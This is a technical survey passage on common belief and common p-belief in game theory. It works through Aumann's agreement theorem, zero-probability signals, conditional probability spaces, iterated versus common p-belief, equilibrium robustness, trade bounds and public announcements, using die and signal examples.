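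*Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (Hellman 2013) describes two traders in this position. There are nine equally likely states, and a company has good news at states 4 and 9. Anne's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}, and Bob's should be {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. But Bob reads his signals with a faulty device that reports "4, 5 or 6" when it should report "1, 2 or 3". Each trader buys shares if the probability of good news is at least 0.3 and sells otherwise.

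Suppose the state is 2. Anne gives good news probability 1/4 and sells, while Bob gives it 1/3 and buys. Anne reasons that Bob would have sold if the state were 1, 2 or 3, so she concludes that it is 4. The next day both want to buy, and by the third day they are commonly certain that the state is 4. Anne processed her own signal correctly, but she never considered that Bob might have misread his.

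### Hearing something that had probability zero

In these examples every cell has positive prior probability. If a player learns something that had probability zero, the formula for the posterior is undefined, and the model has to specify the posterior separately. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Common Knowledge with Probability 1*, looked for a condition on players' information that matches common belief in such models, as Aumann's meet matches common knowledge. They use "know" to mean "be certain", so their "common knowledge" is what this report calls common belief. Two examples with three states each show why Aumann's condition does not carry over unchanged.

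Suppose the states u, v and w have prior probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and both players are told which state holds. If told "w", they ignore the message and keep their prior beliefs. The cell of the meet containing w is {w}, so {w} is common knowledge at w by Aumann's condition, but both players assign it probability 0.

The players are also wrong about their own beliefs. At w, a player gives probability 1/2 to u and 1/2 to v. At u they would be certain of u, and at v they would be certain of v. So at w they are certain that they give probability 1 to one of these states, but they give 1/2 to each.

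Brandenburger and Dekel rule this out by requiring posteriors to be proper, meaning that a player who learns a cell gives it probability 1 even if its prior probability was zero. Game theorists make a similar assumption when they ask how players would reason at a point in a game that should never have been reached. With proper posteriors, any event that is common knowledge, as defined by the meet, is also common belief.

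The converse fails in the other example. The states are again u, v and w, but now u and w have probability 1/2 each and v has probability 0. Player 1's cells are {u} and {v, w}, and player 2's are {u, v} and {w}. At u, player 1 is certain of {u} because they observe it, and player 2 is certain of it because v has probability 0. Player 2 is certain that player 1 is certain, and so on, so {u} is common belief at u. But v connects the players' cells, as state 2 does in the die example, so the meet is the single cell {u, v, w}.

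In a finite model with a common prior, one could delete v. This does not work in general, because every state in an infinite model may have probability zero. Brandenburger and Dekel instead add events to the players' information. The *posterior completion* of a player's information adds every event to which the player gives posterior probability 0 at every state. The completed information then consists of exactly those events to which the player gives posterior probability 0 or 1 at each state.

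In this example both players always give {v} probability 0, so after completion both have the cells {u}, {v} and {w}, and the meet has the same cells.

For the die, completion separates state 2 from the other states. Player 1's cells become {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and player 2's become {1, 3, 4}, {2} and {5, 6}. The meet now has the same cells as player 2's partition. F contains all of {1, 3, 4}, and these are the states at which it is common belief.

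A prior probability of zero is not enough reason to add an event. Suppose that in the example with u, v and w, all the prior probability is on u, and that on hearing "v or w" player 1 gives each probability 1/2. The prior gives {v} probability 0, but player 1 never becomes certain of {v}. Adding {v} would credit player 1 with a distinction they cannot make.

Completion leaves one problem. In the die example {2} is now a cell of the meet and lies inside F, but F is not common belief at 2, where player 2 is certain that it is false. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore count only non-null events, which everyone gives positive probability whenever they are true. Their theorem says that, if posteriors are proper, A is common belief at ω exactly when there is an event G such that:

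- G is a non-null event in the meet of the completed information and contains ω.
- G lies inside A, apart from states to which the players always give probability 0.

Every such G is evident. With completed information, each player is certain either of G or of its negation, and a player who gives G positive probability cannot be certain of its negation. So everyone is certain of G whenever it is true.

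### Conditional probabilities without a prior to condition

A proper posterior after a zero-probability event must give that event probability 1, but the prior places no other restriction on it. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, use a framework that treats conditional probabilities as basic. A conditional probability space, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1955, consists of a family of conditioning events and a probability distribution p_G for each event G in the family. The distributions must satisfy two conditions:

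- p_G(G) = 1.
- If E ⊆ F ⊆ G, and F and G are conditioning events, then p_G(E) = p_G(F) · p_F(E).

The second condition, called the chain rule, determines p_F(E) whenever p_G(F) is positive. If p_G(F) is zero, both sides are zero whatever p_F is, so p_G does not restrict p_F. At each state, a player uses the smallest of their conditioning events that contains the state.

Yang and Brandenburger use an example with four states, a, b, c and d. Before learning anything, Alice and Bob are both certain of d. What they hear may contradict this:

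| Player | Hears | Is then certain of |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | "a or d" | d |
| Alice | "b or c" | b |
| Bob | "a, b or c" | c |
| Bob | "d" | d |

Consider the event {b}. Alice gives it probability 1 at b and c, and Bob gives it probability 0 at every state. To find out where both facts are common belief, we start with these two sets of states. In each round, a player keeps only those states at which they are also certain of the other player's set from the previous round:

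| Round | Alice's set | Bob's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {b, c} | {a, b, c, d} |
| 1 | {b, c} | {a, b, c} |
| 2 | {b, c} | {a, b, c} |

Round 1 removes no states from Alice's set, because she is always certain of the set of all states. It removes d from Bob's set, because he is certain of {b, c} when he is certain of c but not when he is certain of d. In round 2, Alice is certain of b and therefore of {a, b, c}, and Bob is certain of c and therefore still of {b, c}, so neither set changes. Only b and c are in both sets. At these states, it is common belief that Alice is certain of b and that Bob is certain that b is false.

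Aumann's agreement theorem rules out such disagreement when players share a prior that gives positive probability to every cell. Alice and Bob share a prior, but at b and c both have heard something that the prior gave probability zero.

Yang and Brandenburger trace the disagreement to a gap between what the players learn and what they are sure of. Alice learns only "b or c" but reasons as if she had learned b. They call a conditional probability space 1-closed if it has no such gap, meaning that any event that receives probability 1 inside a conditioning event is itself a conditioning event. If a space is not 1-closed, one can add the missing events, together with the unions and intersections they create, and extend the probabilities to the larger family. With finitely many states, repeating this produces a 1-closed space.

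In the example, a single repetition removes the common belief in disagreement. Bob then learns the exact state, and so does Alice, except that at a she still learns only "a or d". Alice gives {b} probability 1 only at b, and Bob gives it probability 0 at a, c and d. At b Alice is not certain of {a, c, d}, and at a, c and d Bob is not certain of {b}, so both sets are empty after one round.

This repair changes what the players believe. At c, Alice used to be certain of b, but now she learns {c} and is certain of c. The players also still disagree about what they would believe on learning only "b or c", since Alice would be certain of b and Bob of c. Yang and Brandenburger's agreement theorem for 1-closed spaces therefore needs a further condition, that the players have the same probabilities given the smallest conditioning event they share at the actual state. They must also be certain of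 their own probabilities.

If players are certain of their own probabilities and their spaces are 1-closed, an event that is common belief and true is common knowledge. In the die example, after the spaces are closed, player 1 learns {1} when the roll is 1 but still learns {1, 2} when it is 2. Player 2 still learns {1, 3, 4} at 1, 3 and 4. At 1, 3 and 4, neither player's information now includes any other state, so F is common knowledge there. The event that the roll is not 2 remains common belief at 2 but is not common knowledge, since it is false.

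### Players with different priors

Common belief depends only on posteriors, so the players need not share a prior. Brandenburger and Dekel note that their results extend to players with different priors.

In the die example, whether F is common belief depends on which player assigns probability zero to a 2. If player 1 does, while player 2 thinks all six rolls equally likely, F is still common belief at 1, 3 and 4, because in those states only player 1's information ever leaves a 2 possible. If instead player 2 assigns probability zero to a 2, while player 1 thinks all six rolls equally likely, then player 1 is unsure of F on hearing "1 or 2", and F is not common belief at any state.

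Without a common prior, common belief in different posteriors is easy to get. In an example of Hellman's, neither of two players can tell three states apart. Player 1 thinks all three equally likely, while player 2 gives the first probability 0 and the others 1/2 each. Player 1 therefore gives the event "first or second" probability 2/3, and player 2 gives it 1/2. Each player's posterior is the same at every state, so it is common belief everywhere that the two posteriors differ.

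Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, doubt that it always makes sense to speak of a prior. It does when two firms each take one soil sample from a tract of land and published experiments show how samples relate to oil, because both firms really did have the same information at an earlier stage. Often people have beliefs with no such earlier stage. One can still construct a model of those beliefs and treat it as common to the players, but this does not give them a prior.

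### Which laws survive

Common knowledge has the main logical properties of individual knowledge, including negative introspection: if something is not common knowledge, that too is common knowledge.

If an event is common belief, that fact is itself common belief, and the players can never commonly believe both an event and its negation. But common belief can lack negative introspection even though every individual player has it. When the loaded die shows 2, F is not common belief. Yet player 1, who has heard "1 or 2", is certain that the roll is 1 and therefore that F is common belief. So it is not common belief that F is not common belief. Player 2, who has heard "2, 5 or 6", is certain that it is common belief that the roll is 5 or 6.

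Battigalli and Bonanno give an everyday example. One person knows how to spell the name of the game theorist Harsanyi. Another thinks it is "Harsaniy" and is wrongly certain that this spelling is common belief between them.

In both cases somebody is wrong about what is commonly believed, and this is the only way for negative introspection to fail. Bonanno and Nehring (1999), in *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief*, prove that, for players who are introspective and never believe contradictions, three conditions are equivalent:

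- Common belief has negative introspection.
- Whenever a player believes that A is common belief, it is.
- Whenever one player believes that A is common belief, so does every other player.

Suppose negative introspection holds and A is not common belief. Then it is common belief that A is not common belief. Every player therefore believes that A is not common belief, so no player can believe that it is. The second condition follows.

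Conversely, suppose the second condition holds and A is not common belief. Then no player believes that A is common belief, and by introspection each is certain that they do not believe it. Each player would believe that A was common belief if it were, so each is certain that it is not. "A is not common belief" is therefore an evident event, so it is common belief whenever it is true.

The second and third conditions are equivalent because A is common belief if and only if everyone believes that it is.

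The earlier paper *Intersubjective Consistency of Beliefs and the Logic of Common Belief* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1995) gives another equivalent condition that looks weaker: if one player believes that A is common belief, no player believes that A is false. The loaded die violates this condition at state 2, where player 1 believes that F is common belief and player 2 is certain that F is false.

Bonanno and Nehring's condition is much weaker than requiring all beliefs to be true. If beliefs are true at every state, anyone who believes that another person believes A must also believe A. The condition instead allows lasting disagreement. Suppose one player is always certain that a hidden coin shows heads and the other is always certain that it shows tails. One of them is always wrong. But each player's view is common belief, and so is their disagreement. The only common belief about the coin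 itself is that it shows heads or tails. Both players are right about what is common belief, and negative introspection holds.

In a finite model with a common prior and no zero-probability cells, common belief satisfies truth and negative introspection at every state with positive probability. If a player at one such state considers another possible, then at that other state the player also considers the first possible, so common belief at these states behaves like common knowledge. Truth or negative introspection can fail only if the prior gives some state probability zero, as with the die, or if the players' priors differ, as with the two spellings.

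Where common belief lacks negative introspection, it still satisfies two weaker laws that negative introspection would imply. The first is that the players commonly believe that their common beliefs are true, and the second depends on the number of players. The logician Andreas Herzig conjectured that adding the first law to the properties that common belief keeps would give a complete logic of common belief. Ågotnes disproved this and showed that adding both laws gives a complete logic for any fixed number of two or more players. If the number of players is not fixed, the second law no longer applies and Herzig's shorter list is complete.

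Recovering negative introspection does not make common belief the same as common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief*, study a stronger requirement called intersubjective caution, which requires that a player who believes something is common belief also knows that it is. Player 1 is not cautious on hearing "1 or 2", because the whisper does not rule out a 2. Battigalli and Bonanno report that common belief and common knowledge coincide if the players commonly know that everyone is cautious and that only true things are commonly believed.

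## Common p-belief: replacing certainty by high probability

Suppose again that the die is loaded so that a 1 comes up once in a million rolls. The event F, that the roll is at most 4, is still not common belief at any state, although at a roll of 3 the only obstacle is the probability of about one in 400,000 that player 2 assigns to a 1.

Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced certainty with p-belief, which is belief with probability at least p. An event A is common p-belief at a state if every order of p-belief in A holds there. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it is true. Equivalently, A is common p-belief at a state if some p-evident event contains the state and implies that everyone p-believes A.

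With the loaded die, {3, 4} is the p-evident event we need. At 3 and 4, player 1 has heard the exact roll and is certain of {3, 4}, and player 2 assigns it a probability of about 1 − 1/400,000. Both players are also certain of F there, so F is common 0.99999-belief at 3 and 4.

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguish common "almost-knowledge" of this kind from "almost-common" knowledge, which means many orders of knowledge but not all. The two can differ greatly. At a roll of 3, the players have only two orders of mutual belief in F, yet they come very close to common belief in the first sense. By contrast, at the first of the 1,000 equally likely states on the line, the event "not the last state" is mutual belief of order 998. But every posterior in that model for an event and its higher orders is 0, 1/2 or 1, so p-belief with p above 1/2 is the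 same as certainty, and the event is not common p-belief at any state for any such p.

### The highest p at each state

Take the fair die and E, the event that the roll is at most 3. Player 2 is never certain of E, so E is not even mutual belief. With the threshold at 0.6, the round-by-round procedure gives:

| Round | Event going in | Player 1 0.6-believes it on | Player 2 0.6-believes it on | Both do on |
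|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3} |
| 2 | {1, 3} | {3} | {1, 3, 4} | {3} |
| 3 | {3} | {3} | ∅ | ∅ |

State 1 drops out in round 2 because player 1, having heard "1 or 2", assigns {1, 3} a probability of only 1/2. Player 2 then assigns {3} a probability of 1/3, so state 3 drops out in round 3. E is therefore not common 0.6-belief at any state. If we lower the threshold to 1/2, state 1 stays in, round 2 returns {1, 3}, and the procedure stops.

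We can also find the highest p for which E is common p-belief at a state without trying out values. The strength of an event G is the smallest probability that either player gives to G or to E at any state in G. We can use G to show that E is common p-belief at the states in G exactly when p is no greater than the strength of G. The highest p at a state is therefore the greatest strength of any event that contains the state.

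The strength of {1, 3} is 1/2, and no event containing 1 does better. If the event leaves out 2, player 1 gives it at most 1/2 on hearing "1 or 2". If it includes 2, player 2 gives E only 1/3 at 2. An event containing 3 but not 1 has strength at most 1/3, because it must also leave out 4, where player 1 is certain that E is false, and player 2 then gives the event only 1/3 at 3. The highest p for which E is common p-belief is therefore 1/2 at states 1 and 3. At state 2 it is 1/3, which {1, 2, 3} achieves. At states 4, 5 and 6 player 1 is certain that E is false, so no positive p works.

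F reaches a higher level of common p-belief at some states because it includes 4. The strength of {3, 4} for F is 2/3, so F is common 2/3-belief at 3 and 4 even when the die is fair.

### Chains without conjunctions

An event is iterated p-belief if player 1 p-believes it, player 1 p-believes that player 2 p-believes it, and so on, alternating between the players, and the same holds with the players swapped. This is equivalent to common belief when p = 1, but it can be weaker than common p-belief when p is below 1, as Morris shows with the die example at p = 0.6.

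Player 1 0.6-believes E on {1, 2, 3}, and player 2 does on {1, 3, 4}. On {3, 4}, player 1 0.6-believes that player 2 0.6-believes E. Applying either player's belief operator to any of these three events gives one of the three again, so every chain of 0.6-beliefs about E holds on {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} or {3, 4}. State 3 is the only state in all three events, so E is iterated 0.6-belief at state 3.

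After hearing "1, 3 or 4", player 2 gives {1, 3} and {3, 4} probability 2/3 each but gives their intersection, {3}, only 1/3. In that cell, {1, 3} is where player 1 0.6-believes E, and {3, 4} is where player 1 0.6-believes that player 2 0.6-believes E. Iterated p-belief requires player 2 to p-believe each of these two statements separately, while common p-belief requires player 2 to p-believe their conjunction.

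Iterated p-belief also has a fixed-point definition, but it requires a collection of events, while common p-belief requires only one event. The collection must contain the events "player 1 p-believes E" and "player 2 p-believes E". For every event in the collection, the events that player 1 p-believes it and that player 2 p-believes it must also be in the collection. E is iterated p-belief at a state if every event in some such collection is true there. The three events above form such a collection for the die.

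### Repeated and weak common p-belief

Repeated common p-belief, which includes E in the event believed at every level, implies common p-belief, and the two are nearly equivalent when p is close to 1. If E is common p-belief, each player p-believes E and also p-believes some p-evident event, so they give the conjunction probability at least 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. E is therefore repeated common (2p − 1)-belief. For example, common 0.99-belief implies repeated common 0.98-belief.

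Weak common p-belief, which Geanakoplos introduced in 1994, departs much further from the original. An event is weak common p-belief at a state if it is common p-belief there given the players' information, or would be if the players ignored some of it.

Suppose player 1 ignores everything in the whisper except whether it was "5 or 6". Player 1's cells are then {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. In the first cell, player 1 gives probability 3/4 to E and also to player 2 having heard "1, 3 or 4". A player 2 who heard that gives E probability 2/3 and is certain that player 1's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}. So E is weak common 2/3-belief at 1, 3 and 4, even though E is false at 4 and player 1 can tell this from the actual whisper.

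Morris gives a general test for weak common p-belief. Let G₁ be a union of player 1's cells and G₂ a union of player 2's. Suppose E and G₂ each have probability at least p given G₁, and E and G₁ each have probability at least p given G₂. Then E is weak common p-belief at every state in both G₁ and G₂. If no such pair has a given state in both sets, E is not weak common p-belief at that state. Any event with prior probability at least p is therefore weak common p-belief at every state, since we can take both G₁ and G₂ to be Ω.

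For E and the fair die, the highest p under each definition is:

| Roll | Iterated | Common | Repeated common | Weak common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Common p-belief always implies both iterated and weak common p-belief. Weak common p-belief does not imply iterated p-belief, even approximately. In the machine example, where each player learns only a pair of numbers containing the stopping time, let M be the event that the machine ran for at least a second. If M has prior probability at least p, it is weak common p-belief everywhere. But for any r of 1/2 or more, each further step in a chain of beliefs about M rules out another second, so M is iterated r-belief nowhere. Morris left open whether, for r and p above 1/2, an event can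 be iterated p-belief at a state without being weak common r-belief there.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues define (δ, ε)-common knowledge, which allows small errors measured by prior probability and avoids the split between chains and mutual belief. In their alternating version, each event in the chain must lie inside all the earlier ones, and therefore inside their conjunction. They also show how to convert between this notion and weak common p-belief.

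### How far apart the two iterations can be

Morris proves that iterated belief to a very high degree does not guarantee common belief even to a modest degree. For any r > 1/2, any p with r ≤ p < 1, and any small ε > 0, he constructs a model with an event that is iterated p-belief with probability at least 1 − ε but is not common r-belief at any state.

In this example, p = 0.9 and r = 0.6. Each player receives a numbered signal. Signals 1 to 20 are rare, and a very long run of further signals has almost all the probability. A is the event that player 1's signal is not 1.

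Morris chooses the probabilities so that player 2 0.9-believes A at every signal except 1. At every signal except 2, player 1 0.9-believes that player 2 0.9-believes A. The next statement in the chain fails only at player 2's signal 2, the one after that only at player 1's signal 3, and so on. Each statement rules out only one signal of one player, and the signals ruled out earlier are allowed again. At the fortieth step, player 1 0.9-believes at every signal that player 2's signal is not 20. All longer chains then hold everywhere, so A is iterated 0.9-belief whenever both signals are above 20.

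Under common belief, a signal that has been ruled out stays ruled out. After about forty rounds, signals 1 to 20 are ruled out for both players. Player 1 with signal 21 gives each of player 2's rare signals a probability of only 1/40, which is why the chains got past this point. But the twenty rare signals together have probability 1/2, so player 1 does not 0.6-believe that player 2's signal is above 20, and signal 21 is ruled out for player 1. Player 2 with signal 21 then gives probability 20/41 to player 1 having signal 21, which is too high for 0.6-belief that player 1's signal is still in, so signal 21 is ruled out for player 2 as well. The remaining signals in the run are ruled out in the same way, one at a time, until no state is left.

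The construction needs an enormous model, because the number of states limits the gap between iterated and common p-belief. If a player p-believes each of K events, their doubt about the conjunction is at most K(1 − p). A model with n states has only 2ⁿ events, so a collection that establishes iterated p-belief has at most 2ⁿ members. Everyone therefore believes the collection's intersection to degree 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p) whenever it is true. Morris concludes that iterated p-belief implies common belief at that degree.

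The factor 2ⁿ makes the bound weak. For the six-state die the factor is 64, so the bound is positive only for p above 63/64, or about 0.984. For the bound to guarantee common 0.9-belief, p must be at least about 0.9984. With twenty states, p must exceed 0.999999 for the bound to be positive. At state 3 of the die, E is iterated 2/3-belief and common 1/2-belief, but the bound is far below zero.

The bound implies that a model needs at least nine states for an event to be iterated 0.999-belief at a state without being common 0.501-belief there. Morris's construction for the same numbers gives each player about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ possible signals. Some gap between iterated and common p-belief can appear with fewer states, but Morris does not know how many a large gap requires.

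### From prior probability to common p-belief

Below 1/2 the position is different. Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, found that the prior probability of an event then guarantees a certain amount of common belief in it, in every model with a common prior. For two players and r below 1/2,

P(E is common r-belief) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(E)) · (1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

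The bound applies to simple events, which place one condition on each player's own information. The die's E is simple because it requires player 1 to have heard "1 or 2" or "3" and requires nothing of player 2. A simple event with prior probability 0.99 is common 0.4-belief with probability at least 0.97, whatever the players' information. This lower bound falls to 0.745 at r = 0.49 and to zero just below r = 1/2.

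The formula comes from a counting argument that tracks the states removed when the procedure runs from E. A cell fails when its player no longer r-believes the current event. If the part of a failing cell still in the event has probability a, and the part already outside has probability b, then a/(a + b) < r, so a < b · r/(1 − r).

Each state outside the event can help to bring down only one cell. It is outside because one player's cell has failed or never met that player's condition, and that cell has nothing left to lose. The state can therefore only add to the doubts of the other player. Let T be the total probability of all the states that end up outside, including those outside E from the start. The procedure removes at most T · r/(1 − r), so

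T ≤ (1 − P(E)) + T · r/(1 − r).

When r is below 1/2, the ratio r/(1 − r) is below 1, and solving for T gives the bound. When r is 1/2 or more, removing a state can lead to the removal of others with at least the same total probability, so nothing limits how far the process goes. Kajii and Morris prove the general case by linear programming and show that no better bound is possible. With more players, the thresholds must add up to less than 1, so if three players have the same threshold, it must be below 1/3.

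The change at 1/2 is sharp in the machine example. Suppose the machine runs for at least a second with probability 0.99 and continues for each further second with the same probability. A player who has learned a pair of numbers gives the larger one probability 0.99/1.99, or about 0.497. M is then common 0.49-belief at every state where it is true, but it is not common 1/2-belief at any state.

Morris uses the bound to show a limit of his own construction. If r is below 1/2 and an event is iterated p-belief with high probability for some p of at least r, then it is also common r-belief with high probability.

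The bound depends on the common prior, unlike the definition of common p-belief. Kajii and Morris describe two players who learn pairs of numbers much as in the machine example, but each is nearly certain that the lower number in their pair is the true one. Both players can give prior probability as close to 1 as we like to the event that the number is above 2. But a player whose pair is 2 and 3 is nearly certain that the number is 2, a player whose pair is 3 and 4 is nearly certain that it is 3, and so on. As a result, the event is common p-belief at no state, even for small p.

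Whether the players' information is correlated also matters. If their signals are independent, a player's own signal does not change their beliefs about the other's signal. A simple event whose conditions each have probability at least p is then p-evident, so a high prior probability is enough to make it p-evident for p close to 1. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) shows that this also holds in the limit for models whose signals become independent.

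### The smallest noise

The dial example in Kajii and Morris illustrates common p-belief for p above 1/2 when two players see nearly the same thing. Their readings differ by at most 0.01, and the event is that at least one reading is more than 0.05 from 0.3. Each order of certainty rules out another 0.01 on both sides of 0.3.

For p-belief, the set of ruled-out readings grows more slowly. Suppose the previous order has ruled out a stretch of readings around 0.3. A player whose reading is exactly at its edge thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be inside or outside it. To give probability p to the other's reading being outside, the player's reading must be 0.01 × (2p − 1) outside the edge. At p = 0.6, each order therefore widens the stretch by 0.002 on each side, and the stretch covers the whole dial within 250 orders.

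Reducing the noise slows the process but does not change the result. If the readings differ by at most 0.0001, each order rules out a hundredth as much and the process takes about a hundred times as many orders, but eventually no readings are left. More generally, if an event fails whenever both readings are in some stretch of the dial, then for any p above 1/2 it is never common p-belief once the noise is small enough, unless the noise is exactly zero. At p = 1/2 the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so the stretch that is ruled out stops growing, and the event in the example is common 1/2-belief when both readings are at least 0.05 from 0.3.

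### Equilibrium

Common p-belief matters in games where a player gains by acting only if the other player is likely enough to act too. Suppose each of two players can invest at a cost of p, and an investment returns 1 if the other player also invests. A player who assigns probability q to the other investing expects a profit of q − p, so they invest when q is at least p. Suppose also that player 1's investment is worthless if the die shows more than 3.

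At p = 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 invests on hearing either "1 or 2" or "3", and player 2 invests on hearing "1, 3 or 4". On hearing "1 or 2", player 1 gives probability 1/2 to player 2 investing, which is just enough. Player 2 gives probability 2/3 to player 1 investing. Both invest at 1 and 3, exactly where E is common 1/2-belief.

At p = 0.6, player 1 no longer invests on hearing "1 or 2". Player 2 then assigns probability only 1/3 to player 1 investing and does not invest either, so player 1 does not invest on hearing "3". In the only equilibrium, nobody ever invests, although E is iterated 0.6-belief at 3.

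In games of this form, Oyama identifies each equilibrium with the event that both players invest. These events are exactly the p-evident events that imply E. The largest is the event that E is common p-belief, and the smallest is the empty set, since not investing is always a best response to a player who never invests. Morris adds that iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies removes any strategy in which a player invests on more cells than in the largest equilibrium.

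Morris's long-run construction has the same consequence in a game where investing together pays 9 each, investing alone loses 10 and not investing pays nothing. Investing is worthwhile only if the other player invests with probability at least 10/19, just over 1/2. If player 1 would never invest on signal 1, nobody invests at any signal. Yet these payoffs are iterated p-belief with probability close to 1, for p as high as we like.

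Monderer and Samet's general result covers any finite game. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their parts. Suppose the actual payoffs may differ from those of the game we are studying, and let G be the event that it is common p-belief that the payoffs are the same. Then the actual situation has an equilibrium in which everyone plays their part in the p-dominant equilibrium whenever G occurs.

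To prove it, we require every player to play their part whenever they p-believe G, and let them choose freely otherwise. This restricted game has an equilibrium. Because G is p-evident, a player who p-believes G gives probability at least p to the others p-believing it and therefore playing their parts. The player's required action is then a best response, so the equilibrium remains an equilibrium when we lift the requirement.

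An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates alone does worse. Every strict equilibrium of a finite game is p-dominant for some p below 1, so it survives if the payoffs are common p-belief for p close enough to 1. The survey by Kajii and Morris also gives a converse. If the probability of such common p-belief does not approach 1 as the doubts about payoffs shrink, some game has a strict equilibrium that the players will not play in the limit.

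For some equilibria, the bound from prior probabilities removes the need to assume common p-belief. If the players' thresholds add up to less than 1 and the payoffs are as stated with probability close to 1, then with high probability it is common p-belief at those thresholds that the payoffs are as stated. Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium robust if every nearby game of incomplete information has an equilibrium with similar behaviour. A p-dominant equilibrium with such thresholds is robust.

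In one of the survey's games, both players get 1 if both choose A, a player who chooses A alone loses 2, and choosing B always gives 0. A is a best response if the other player chooses A with probability at least 2/3, and B is a best response if the other player chooses B with probability at least 1/3. Both choosing B is robust because 1/3 + 1/3 is below 1, while both choosing A is not robust, although it gives both players more.

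A unique equilibrium need not be robust. Kajii and Morris give an example with three players arranged in a circle, each choosing heads, tails or a safe option worth 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the next player in the circle chooses the opposite side, −1 if that player chooses the same side, and 0 if that player chooses the safe option. In the only equilibrium, which is strict, all three choose the safe option.

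Suppose that in a few unlikely states player 3 has an overriding reason to play heads. Player 1, who watches player 3, has a cell in which those states have probability at least 2/3. Player 1 plays tails there, with an expected payoff of at least 1/3. Player 2, who watches player 1, therefore plays heads on a neighbouring cell, and the same reasoning extends cell by cell to every state. No player ever chooses the safe option, however unlikely the states in which player 3 has that overriding reason.

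*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) extends the question to analysts whose model already has incomplete information and who know each player's hierarchy of beliefs only approximately.

### Revising strategies and trading

Other applications call for other notions. Suppose the investment game has a cost of 0.6, and its payoffs no longer depend on the die. The players start with fixed strategies and occasionally revise them, each choosing the best response to the other's previous strategy. Morris imagines them playing many rounds between revisions, with a new roll each time, so that each learns how often the other invests.

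Player 1 begins by investing on {1, 2, 3} and player 2 on {1, 3, 4}. After one revision, player 1 invests on {3, 4}, where they 0.6-believe that player 2 invested. Player 2 still invests on {1, 3, 4}, because player 1 had invested at two of those three rolls. Further revisions change nothing. Both players invest at every stage only at roll 3, which is also the only roll at which E is iterated 0.6-belief.

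In general, Morris proves that both players always invest at a state if and only if both starting events are iterated p-belief there, where p is the probability that makes investing worthwhile. Each revision responds only to the other player's latest strategy, so nobody needs to believe a conjunction of several stages. Morris does not find this way of revising strategies especially compelling, but he argues that the outcome of a step-by-step process will usually depend on the players' higher-order beliefs, and that common p-belief need not be the right way to measure them.

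The relevant notion for trade is weak common p-belief. Suppose an asset is worth between 0 and 1, player 1 values it at q₁ or more, and player 2 at q₂ or less. Morris proves that if these two facts are weak common p-belief at some state, then q₁ − q₂ is at most 2(1 − p). At p = 0.95, the gain from trade is at most 0.1.

The proof uses only averages. Let G₁ and G₂ be the unions of cells from the test for weak common p-belief, chosen so that player 1 values the asset at q₁ or more in every cell of G₁, and player 2 at q₂ or less in every cell of G₂. The asset's average value over G₁ is then at least q₁. At most a fraction 1 − p of G₁ lies outside G₂, and the asset is worth at most 1 there, so the asset's average value over the overlap of G₁ and G₂ is at least q₁ − (1 − p). The same reasoning for player 2 shows that this average is at most q₂ + (1 − p). Combining the two inequalities gives the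 bound.

Ignoring information does no harm here, because someone who would buy after each of several signals would also buy without knowing which signal had arrived. This argument fails for investing in the coordination game, where the other player's action also depends on the signals. The same bound applies to how far two players' posteriors can differ when the difference is weak common p-belief.

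Morris also proves a partial converse. For any finite simple event that has positive probability and is not weak common p-belief at any state, there is an asset that player 1 values at 1/2 + (1 − p)/4 throughout the event and player 2 values at 1/2 − (1 − p)/4, so both would expect to gain by trading it at a price of 1/2.

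## How announcements, messages and exchanged opinions change common belief

When the die shows 3, both players already know that the roll is at most 4 (F). Suppose someone who saw the roll tells each player that F is true, without the other noticing. Neither player learns anything, so mutual belief in F still ends at order 2.

Now suppose that the same person tells both players together. Both drop states 5 and 6, and each knows that the other has dropped them:

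| Player | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5, 6} | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} |
| 2 | {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5, 6} | {1, 3, 4}, {2} |

At 3, both players have the same cells as before, so neither has learned anything about the roll. But if the roll had been 2, player 2 would now know F. The path out of F ran from 3 to 1 to 2 to 5, and the announcement removes its last link. F is true at every remaining state, so it is now common knowledge.

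The announcement also raises common p-belief in E, the event that the roll is at most 3. At a roll of 3, E was common p-belief only for p up to 1/2, because player 1 might have doubted, after hearing "1 or 2", that player 2 thought E more likely than not. After the announcement, player 2 would be certain of E at a roll of 2. The event {1, 2, 3} now has strength 2/3, so E is common 2/3-belief at 1, 2 and 3.

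### What an announcement of a known fact makes possible

Halpern and Moses use the muddy children to show that such an announcement can have practical effects. A father announces that at least one child has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any child can prove that their own is muddy. The children answer simultaneously and truthfully. If k children are muddy, everyone answers "no" the first k − 1 times, and the muddy children answer "yes" the k-th time.

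The father's statement removes the state in which nobody is muddy. If only one child were muddy, that child would see no mud and answer "yes" to the first question. A round of "no" therefore removes every state with exactly one muddy child, the next round removes every state with exactly two, and so on. After k − 1 rounds, only states with at least k muddy children remain. If exactly k children are muddy, each of them sees only k − 1 muddy foreheads and can infer that their own is muddy too.

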